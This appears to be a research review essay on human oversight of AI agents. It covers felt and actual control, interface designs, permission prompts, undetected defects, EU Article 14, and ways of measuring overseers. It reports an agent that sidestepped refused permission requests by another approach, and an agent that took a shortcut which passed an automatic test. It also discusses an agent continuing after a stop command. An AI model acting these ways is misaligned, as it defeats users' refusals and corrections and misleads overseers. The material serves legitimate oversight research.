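Many assistants have a single setting for how proactive they should be, so someone who wants fewer interruptions may have to accept an assistant that follows her work less closely. Khan and colleagues built a browser assistant called SpotMe that has separate settings for observing and intervening. One group determines whether it may use the screen, the user's speech and her clicks, and the other whether it stays silent, asks before helping or helps directly. SpotMe also records its interventions and some occasions when it considered helping but stayed silent, with its reasons.

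In a study with 16 people, some participants let SpotMe perceive everything but told it to ask first or stay silent. Seeing the record helped them interpret its silence as a choice they could disagree with, rather than a sign that it had stopped following. But participants had to change the settings to change what SpotMe did next, since looking at the record didn't affect that.

People may be less willing to share everything during ordinary work. Participants used the researcher's computer by remote control to explore a public dashboard, so SpotMe could not see their own files or messages. The housing analyst's screen might show tenants' names and bank details, so the analyst would have better reasons to limit what an assistant can see.

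Some participants took on extra work, changing how they clicked, highlighted and spoke so that SpotMe could follow them more easily. This suggests that they had formed an idea of how it worked, but doesn't show whether that idea was right. Khan and colleagues present their findings as observations from a staged session, not as lasting effects. The settings clearly gave users more actual control over when SpotMe intervened, but their effect on felt control and understanding is still unknown.

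### Explanations

Explanations could strengthen felt control, as Pagliari and colleagues expected, or weaken it by making the system a more obvious alternative cause of the outcome. *Aligning Minds and Machines*, a 2026 preprint, tested explanations in a simulated self-driving car. Participants either controlled the car themselves or had help from an AI system, which gave a proximal explanation, a distal one, both or neither.

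The terms "proximal" and "distal" match two of Pacherie's levels of intention. In an invented example, a proximal explanation might be that the car is braking because a van is pulling out, and a distal explanation might be that it is taking the ring road because that is the fastest way to the airport.

Participants felt less in control with AI assistance, and explanations restored some of their sense of control, especially when the AI gave both kinds of explanation. This supports Pagliari and colleagues' expectation, at least for ratings of control. The explanations helped less when participants had said what they wanted and the car did something else. This fits Schreiner and colleagues' finding that ratings of control depend heavily on whether people get the outcome they intended.

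An explanation does not in itself change what the car does. If it makes the driver feel more in charge of the route without giving her more influence over it, it widens the gap between felt and actual control, as settings with no effect can. An explanation could still increase her actual control if it showed her when to intervene and she was able to.

*Aligning Minds and Machines* measured the feeling of control and intentional binding, neither of which tests understanding. A participant might feel reassured by a reason without being able to predict what the car would do at the next junction.

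Bohlen and colleagues also tested a form of explanation. Half of their participants saw charts of how the bicycle model used each of its six inputs, such as temperature and time of day. The model simply adds up the effects of the inputs:

predicted rentals = starting value + effect of temperature + effect of time of day + …

Someone who reads the charts carefully can therefore work out any prediction. In an invented example, a starting value of 190, plus 60 for a warm day and minus 100 for the early morning, gives 150 bikes. The model is about as open as a model can be, but the charts had little effect on whether people chose it. Of those who saw the charts, 64 per cent chose the model, compared with 60 per cent of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

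Participants with the charts also made slightly smaller errors (109 bikes on average, against 116), but this difference was not significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect this small reliably. They did not check whether participants had studied the charts, and they did not measure felt control or understanding. They could have tested understanding well by asking participants to use the charts to predict the model's output for a new hour.

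So the two experiments on explanations leave the question of understanding open, and more explanation is not necessarily better. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fernandes and co-workers, which found that long accounts of an AI model's reasoning can make users perform worse without helping them judge their own performance more accurately.

### Planning before the agent starts

An agent can draft a plan for the user to approve, or ask her questions before it begins. This gives her actual control over every choice the plan mentions, as long as the agent follows it. It may also help her understanding, since she has to think about decisions the agent would otherwise make alone.

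Planning can miss an important choice because neither the user nor the agent mentions it. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine. The agent finds a correct price for state residents, but some of the pupils live in other states, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the entrance. The teacher mentioned the children's ages, expecting them to affect the price, but hadn't thought of residence. The agent could have asked about it, but a long task contains many such choices, and asking about each one would defeat the purpose of delegating.

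People also find it hard to think of alternatives to a choice that looks reasonable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 48 people one or more AI-generated data analyses and asked what they would try next. Only six named a specific variable or statistical model to add or change, and another ten suggested changing these in general terms. Someone who has this difficulty could approve a plan without noticing what it leaves out.

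A plan also doesn't protect someone who abandons it, as one participant in Anthropic's trial did after more than 40 minutes of preparation. These cases are only indications of what can go wrong. To find out whether planning improves control or understanding, researchers would have to assign people to plan or not to plan, then measure both outcomes.

### Showing the choices after the run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose showing users the alternatives after the agent has finished. Their display, which they call an agentic path map, has a column for each complete analysis and a row for each option, such as a variable to adjust for. Marks show which options each analysis used, and a chart shows the result. Users can click an option to read the reasons for it.

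A hypothetical map might show the housing analyst that rents near the tram line rose 4 per cent faster than elsewhere if the agent excluded incomplete records, 1 per cent faster if it kept them, and no faster if it also adjusted for flat size. She could then see what would have happened had she chosen otherwise, which is the second term in the definition of actual control.

The experiment used two questions with disputed answers, one about whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and the other about whether size affects which monkeys win fights. Each of the 48 participants saw a single analysis for one question and a map of three or nine analyses for the other. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. Participants reported what they believed before and after seeing the results, which gives a measure called the weight of advice:

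weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) ÷ (result shown − initial belief)

If someone expects an effect of 1, sees a result of 3 and ends up believing 2.2, the weight they gave the result is (2.2 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.6. The weight would be 0 if they had ignored the result and 1 if they had adopted it completely.

The map reduced the weight people gave to an extreme result by 0.28 on average (interval 0.15 to 0.41), a standardised effect of −0.63. Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the set. This is good evidence that people defer less to one result when they can see that other reasonable analyses disagree with it.

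The experiment probably shows the map at its most useful, because the single analysis was always an extreme one. An agent that picked one of nine analyses at random would choose the highest or lowest only two times in nine, and there is less to correct when the result is near the middle. The alternatives also came from human experts, who had judged them reasonable. An agent that invents its own alternatives might fill the map with poor ones.

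Participants spent about 138 seconds longer on the map than on the single analysis. On a nine-point scale, they rated the map's material 0.67 points more complex and its presentation 0.41 points more demanding. They may also have put more useful effort into learning from it, but the 0.18-point increase was too uncertain to rely on. Showing nine analyses instead of three made no clear difference, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. About two-thirds of participants preferred the map.

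*Agentic Path Maps* describes the benefit as better understanding, but the experiment did not test whether participants could explain why the results differed or find a mistake in one of them. Participants also seem not to have taken in everything the map implied. People who realise that reasonable analyses contradict each other should usually become less certain, yet the range of answers participants considered plausible was hardly wider with the map than with the single analysis.

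Five participants said they felt more agency with the map, including one who felt they had done more of the work. Participants didn't rate how much control they felt, so these comments can't show how common the feeling was. They couldn't choose an analysis or run a new one, so their actual control stayed the same.

In real work, a map that let people pick an analysis would give them more control, but it would also make it easier to pick the result they wanted, a concern two participants raised. A housing analyst whose manager hopes to see rising rents could choose the 4 per cent and leave out the rest. Publishing the whole map with the report would make that harder.

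### Showing the choices during the run

Sidecar, a panel designed by Pu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, sits next to the main chat and shows users an agent's choices while it is still working. A second AI model follows the agent's work and lists decisions the user didn't specify, along with ideas she might explore. If she is building a website for organising shared meals, the panel might list the formula the agent chose for calculating the number of dishes. She can ask the panel questions and prepare her next instruction there, but the panel cannot change the agent's work.

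Sixteen employees of a large technology company tried the panel. Half made short videos and half built small web tools, and each person worked once with the panel and once without it. The typical wait for the agent was just over a minute in both conditions. Participants spent 13 per cent of that time on other browser tabs with the panel and 35 per cent without it.

| What participants rated, from 1 to 7 | Without the panel | With the panel |
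|---|---|---|
| Feeling involved in the AI's work | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considering alternatives they would have missed alone | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Understanding the AI's activity during the wait | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Noticing choices they had not requested | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Effort | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The numbers are medians. The rises in involvement, alternatives considered and mental demand were significant after correction for the number of questions, but the rise in effort was significant only before correction. The two ratings closest to understanding did not change significantly.

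Feeling involved is related to felt control, but people can feel closely involved without feeling in control, as when they watch a football match. Pu and colleagues didn't ask participants how much in control they felt, and they didn't measure deference, so their results can't show whether the panel would have the same effect as a path map.

The panel may increase actual control by letting people act sooner. Six participants discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them saw what kind of game it was building and intervened. Without the panel, this participant had understood what the agent was doing only on seeing the result. Users could stop the agent in both conditions, but they first had to see a reason to do so.

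Participants opened 45 of the panel's 112 suggestions and sometimes found them too much. One said each suggestion made him think a step ahead, and the next one arrived before he had finished. A designer wanted to know how the agent had picked the font but had no interest in its algorithms. A useful panel would therefore have to select decisions that the user cares about and can judge, which is difficult because the decisions she can't judge may matter most.

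The two designs suit different problems. A panel can keep the agent from spending an hour on the wrong task, but it can't show, while the work is in progress, how much each choice will change the result. A path map can show this, but only after the agent has done the work several times, which takes more computing. It also works poorly for actions that can't be repeated, such as buying tickets.

### Whether people use what they see

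Even when an interface displays a choice, users may not think about it. *Atlas* (2026) describes 12 researchers who all had difficulty working out what their AI agents had decided and why. One of them, who sometimes got a structured list of options with reasons, reported following the agent's top recommendation 80 per cent of the time. He may have been right to if the recommendations were good, but the list alone can't show whether he weighed the other options.

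*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that visible effort can be misleading. Participants worked with a coding agent on programs with a planted defect. Many inspected the code, ran tests and sent further instructions without examining the assumption that would have revealed the defect. One concluded that the solution was correct because the available tests had passed, and others asked the agent to write the tests.

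To show that an interface feature improves understanding, researchers need to test the understanding of both people who had the feature and people who didn't. Higher ratings of involvement or longer reading times are not enough.

The table compares the features on felt control, actual control, understanding and cost. "Not measured" means that none of the studies named in that row measured that outcome.

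| Feature | Felt control | Actual control | Understanding | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to adjust a result (Dietvorst and colleagues; Bohlen and colleagues) | Not measured; more people chose the model | Higher, within the permitted range | Not measured | Some changes made good forecasts worse, but average errors fell |
| Corrections that teach the system (Pu and colleagues, as a proposal) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured; finding errors may lower trust |
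| Editable AI proposals (Amin and colleagues) | Possibly slightly lower | Manual tools unchanged; not measured | Self-ratings only, no clear change | No clear change in time or workload |
| User starts the help (Khan and colleagues; Pu and colleagues; Amin and colleagues) | Not measured separately | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Separate settings for perceiving and acting (Khan and colleagues) | Effect unknown | Higher over when the system intervenes | Effect unknown | Some users adapted their behaviour to the system |
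| Explanations (*Aligning Minds and Machines*; Bohlen and colleagues) | Partly restored in the driving simulation | Not changed by the explanation itself | Not measured | Not measured |
| Planning before the run (Herdağdelen and colleagues, one case) | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | More than 40 minutes in that case |
| Alternatives shown after the run (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Not measured; five favourable comments | Unchanged in the experiment | Not tested; deference fell | About 138 seconds more, and more mental effort |
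| Decisions shown during the run (Pu and colleagues) | Not measured; involvement rose | Earlier chances to intervene; not measured | Self-ratings only, no clear change | Higher mental demand |

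## Whether feeling in charge makes a better overseer

An interface can make the housing analyst feel more involved in her agent's work without helping her catch its mistakes. To correct a mistake before the report goes out, she has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, have the power to change it and be willing to do so. If she got through each step 80 per cent of the time, she would correct only 41 per cent of the mistakes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

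Feeling in charge could make overseers more willing to act and perhaps more attentive, but it could also lead them to think they have already checked enough. It can't give them power they lack, and it is no substitute for understanding.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A report on rents would probably fall outside these categories. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that enables overseers to do the things in the table, which are sorted by the steps of oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists most of them, and the legal site activeMind.legal gives the full wording on stopping a system.

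| Step | What Article 14 says overseers must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Monitor the system and detect anomalies; stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output |
| Understanding it | Understand the system's capacities and limitations; interpret its output correctly |
| Having the power to act | Decide not to use the system; disregard, override or reverse its output; stop it safely |
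| Being willing to act | Nothing specific, although awareness of over-reliance may help |

None of these items concerns whether overseers feel in control. Someone who understands a system and can stop it meets the requirements even if she feels like a bystander, and feeling fully in charge does not make up for misreading the output.

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make overseers aware of this bias is hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes. For example, a provider's warning about over-reliance will do little good if reviewers' employers give them two minutes per case.

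The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry association, reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it includes Article 14, which is in section 2. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

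### How the feeling might help

People may pay more attention to outcomes they feel responsible for. In *Beyond self-serving bias* (2017), Beyer and colleagues had participants take actions with more or less negative outcomes, either alone or when another player could also have acted. Participants reported less agency over the outcomes when the other player was there, even though it was always obvious who had caused them. An electrical brain response was also weaker, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that participants monitored the outcomes less closely.

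Le and colleagues found a similar fall in ratings of control when an artificial partner could step in, so delegating to an agent might weaken attention in the same way. But the other player's presence could have reduced both the feeling of control and the monitoring without either affecting the other. Reacting to an outcome on a screen is also much easier than finding an error that nobody has pointed out.

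It is more intuitive that feeling in charge would affect an overseer's willingness to investigate problems. An analyst who felt as little responsibility for her report as Wei and colleagues' respondent felt for an AI-written codebase might leave an odd figure for someone else to investigate.

### How it might mislead

An analyst who feels in charge may also stop checking too soon. In the study by Ma and colleagues, trust in AI and comfort with delegating were associated with more confidence but not with better work. Many analysts in Anthropic's trial felt that the recommendation was their own, even though coin flips had shaped the choices behind it. People in Chen and Zhang's experiments took slightly more risk when they felt more in control.

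Someone nominally in charge may also take the blame for failures she could not have prevented. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) apply the term to people who use AI agents. They quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of a ChatGPT agent, in which the company assured users that "you're always in control" because the agent would ask permission before important actions and users could interrupt it. Passi and Singh object that a pause button is little help to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

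If the housing analyst's agent deletes incomplete records and neither the report nor the log mentions it, she has no control over the error, even if she reviews the work carefully. Her name is still on the cover. If she also feels in charge, she may accept the blame, as Vaccaro's participants often did with settings that worked at random.

### Silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me*, from October 2026, compares how well people thought they had checked an agent's work with how well they had actually checked it. In the study, 36 people, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and passed the checks despite a silent defect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

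In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. After a $50 charge and a $50 refund, it would show a balance of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the mistake. Someone had to think of testing a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The table shows how far they got with the other 43.

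| Where the review stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in general terms | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the first three groups, which total 34 cases, participants never produced evidence of the defect, so they failed at the first step of oversight. They could edit the code whenever they liked, so a lack of power was not the main obstacle.

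Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 79 per cent of the missed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.12 when they missed a silent defect and 4.30 when they fixed one.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 3.49 for defects they missed and 4.14 for defects they fixed. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than people who gave low ones. People seem to be able to tell when they have made more effort than usual, but not whether they have checked enough.

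Knowledge of the work probably mattered too. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not clearly related to success.

The study measured confidence in the result, but not whether participants felt in charge of the agent. Someone can feel powerless and still be sure the code is right. The tasks also had low stakes, and one participant said they would have checked more in serious work. Even so, the study gives good reason not to treat an overseer's confidence as evidence of oversight.

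### Permission requests

Many agents ask for permission before they change a file or run a command. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. In the survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 63 per cent sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. They knew mainly what they could see, such as changes to files, and were less sure how an agent made decisions or used their data.

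With only partial understanding, survey respondents relied on rules of thumb. Of those surveyed, 98 per cent were more willing to grant an agent read access than other kinds of access. Most looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77 per cent), and at unexpected requests (64 per cent). These rules are sensible, but people did not always apply them carefully. Only 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them, and 21 per cent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so actual behaviour may be less careful than they reported.

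Refusing a request blocks one command but does not always give people control over the result, because the agent may reach the same unwanted result another way. One interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals.

Salerno and colleagues cite a figure of 93 per cent for the share of permission prompts that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve. This sounds like rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that most requests are harmless. A better measure is how well a reviewer tells harmful requests from harmless ones:

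discrimination = P(refuses | harmful request) − P(refuses | harmless request)

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and two reviewers each approve 930. Discrimination is the share of harmful requests a reviewer refuses minus the share of harmless ones. The first reviewer reads every request and refuses all 20 harmful ones and 50 harmless ones, so her discrimination is 20/20 − 50/980 = 0.95. The second refuses 70 at random, which on average is 7 per cent of each kind, so his is 0.07 − 0.07 = 0. Both approve 93 per cent of requests, so the approval rate doesn't measure how well a reviewer separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

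An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues also describe, comes closer to measuring this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that participants wrote for the agent stopped fewer of these actions than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model, even though writing the rules might be expected to make people feel most in charge. When participants could set standing rules, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them, so they still made the decisions at the moment when they were likely to approve.

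### How experienced developers check

Approving requests is only one part of overseeing an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. Several felt they had little control over how their agents operated, but that feeling did not appear to make them watch more closely.

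When reviewing the agent's work, they often relied on shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with unfamiliar technology.

The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed the supplied checks, which shows how the second shortcut can fail. The last shortcut is the most worrying, because it means people do the least checking on the subjects they understand worst. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

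Some developers were stricter. One approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues made decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes they didn't plan to keep.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, not as laziness. That is plausible for the developers they interviewed, who mostly broke work into small pieces that were easy to test. The researchers caution that longer and more complex tasks need separate study.

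### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic about the same habits. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they extend Bainbridge's argument about automated plants to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say overseers need attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the work, and that these fade as people do less of the work and spend more time approving it.

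They add that developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries without reading the details, training could favour systems that produce more such summaries, which would make careless approval even easier. They present this loop as a possibility and do not report observing it.

Older research on automation supports the idea that people lose skills they don't use, but there is still little evidence that overseeing AI agents has this effect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of chatbots, writing and other kinds of automation, along with developers' own accounts. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to spend months tracking how many errors people catch when they oversee agents.

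*Looks Fine to Me* found the opposite over a single session. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the next three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks they did were better. One participant said they suspected a trap, so some of the gain may have come from suspecting a test. Still, people can get better at oversight when they learn what they missed, although they often don't get that feedback in ordinary work.

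Attention may fade much faster than skill. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive, but it fits Passi and Singh's argument that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because success makes people complacent.

### Right answer, wrong method

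Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do routine scientific work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

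An invented example shows why the method matters. Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 3, which is also the third fly's figure. In another recording, the figures are 1, 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the average is 4 but the third fly's figure is still 3. Someone who checked only the answer for the first recording would have no reason to distrust the answer for the second.

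Examining the process can be a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing users a few cues that matter for the task. In the fruit fly laboratory, the lead researcher could look at a graph of the movements of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

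Such a cue helps only someone who knows how flies walk, and it doesn't reveal every error. If the agent shifted every label by one video frame, for example, the graph would still look plausible.

These cases show how oversight can fail, but not how often. The laboratory was looking for failures, and Passi and Singh chose revealing ones. Passi also co-wrote the other two papers (Dhanorkar et al. and Mitchell et al.), so the papers' agreement is not independent support.

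### When less checking is reasonable

If an agent rarely makes mistakes, reviewing everything it does may waste time. A check is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability of a serious error, d is the probability that the check finds it, L is the loss this would prevent and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes an hour and finds 40 per cent of errors, roughly the share of silent defects that participants fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*. If an error costs 100 hours to put right and occurs in one report in 20, the check saves 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2 hours on average, so it is worth doing. If errors occur in one report in 200, it saves only 0.2 hours. But if the city used the report to set rent support, and an error cost 2,000 hours to put right, the check would save 4 hours even at the lower error rate.

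This supports the developers who read every line of some programs but hardly looked at their prototypes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly proposes adjusting oversight to how important a task is, how easily someone can verify the result and whether its effects are reversible. By this standard, an agent needs closer control when it sends an email than when it drafts one.

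The analyst has to know how often the agent makes mistakes, which is hard to establish. If she checked reports perfectly, she would need about 300 in a row with no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If her checks found only 40 per cent of errors, she would need about 750. She would learn very little from twenty reports that looked fine, although they might well make her feel that she had the agent under control.

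The formula also treats her ability to find errors as fixed. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, each skipped check makes later ones slightly less effective, so some checks are worth doing just to stay in practice. The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists in 2026 for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. One of them, an early-career biologist, described deliberately limiting AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach. The analyst could similarly clean the data herself for every tenth report and compare her result with the agent's. This would probably teach her more about the agent than skimming all ten, because general checks found so little in *Looks Fine to Me*.

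Mitchell and colleagues argue that people will not simply adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, but an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise while it works. This difference is a good reason for caution about irreversible actions, but a weaker argument against checking the agent only lightly as it works when the user can examine the finished work before anyone uses it.

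### Measuring what overseers do

Neither confidence nor approval rates show whether someone is overseeing an agent well, so several researchers propose recording behaviour. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) begins with a study in which 56 people at a technical university answered questions about short videos and then saw answers attributed to an AI system. After each answer, they rated their trust in the system and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject its help, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task fully.

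Trust strongly predicted willingness to delegate, but even when participants' trust was high, they chose to verify or reject the help 79 per cent of the time. However, they were only stating intentions, and nothing depended on their choice. People who say they would verify an answer may not do so when they are busy.

Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording what people do during a task, in what they call a delegation trace:

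D = ⟨s, o, r⟩

In this formula, s is the scope of what the person delegated, o is the checking she did, and r is whether she recovered control when something went wrong. Suppose the housing analyst delegates the whole analysis, compares 20 deleted records with the original file, finds that the agent was wrong to delete them, and has it run the analysis again. Her colleague delegates only the charts and checks nothing. The analyst delegated more but oversaw the work better, so a measure based only on how much people delegate would wrongly rank her colleague as the better overseer. Chiatti and colleagues have not yet tested the method.

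Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signs to track. Review time might fall while approvals stay constant, people might disagree with the agent less often, or they might stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign is ambiguous. For example, a reviewer may disagree less because the agent has improved. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect.

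A more direct test is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the overseer catches. The share caught estimates d in the formula for when a check is worthwhile. If the analyst caught 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimate would be 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 19 to 64 per cent. But the result applies only to errors like the planted ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, success ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest silent defect to 75 per cent on the easiest. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before anyone relies on the work.

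Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. A reviewer whose manager tracks her reading time can leave the page open without reading it. Tests with planted errors are harder to game, but a manager could still use the results to blame reviewers who lacked the time or training to do better.

None of these proposals requires asking overseers how much in control they feel, but adding that question would be easy and would let researchers finally test whether people who feel more in charge catch more errors. Researchers would need to compare people with the same powers, the same task and similar knowledge. Otherwise, skill and real authority might make an overseer both feel in charge and do well, even if the feeling itself didn't help.

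### Meaningful human control

Behavioural measures could also help test whether people have what philosophers call meaningful human control. *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control* (Tiebosch, 2024) discusses an influential version of the idea by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its actions must be traceable to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

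Tiebosch gives the example of Mark, who asks an AI system to diagnose a patient. The system does what he wants, so it meets the tracking condition. But Mark has no medical training and doesn't know how the system works. If the diagnosis is wrong, the law might hold him liable, but it would be hard to call him morally responsible. The tracing condition rules out treating him as a moral crumple zone.

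Tiebosch argues that research on the sense of agency supports the tracking condition. In several experiments, people felt in control when a system served their broader goals, even if it overrode their immediate commands. These results suggest that the condition matches how people experience control. But feeling in control is poor evidence that a particular system meets the condition, since people can feel that way simply because they got what they wanted. A test of tracking has to change what the user wants and check whether the system's behaviour changes too, which amounts to measuring actual control. A test of tracing has to check whether the responsible person can explain and predict what the system does, and planted errors could show whether she can catch its mistakes.

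A person can have meaningful control over a system that doesn't always obey their latest command. Tiebosch describes a possible rule by which a system follows an immediate wish only if it doesn't conflict with a broader one. A car might refuse to turn into a one-way street because its driver also wants to arrive safely. By the same rule, an agent might keep running after the housing analyst tells it to stop, on the grounds that she still wants her report. Article 14 would not allow this in a high-risk system, because the overseer must be able to stop the system.
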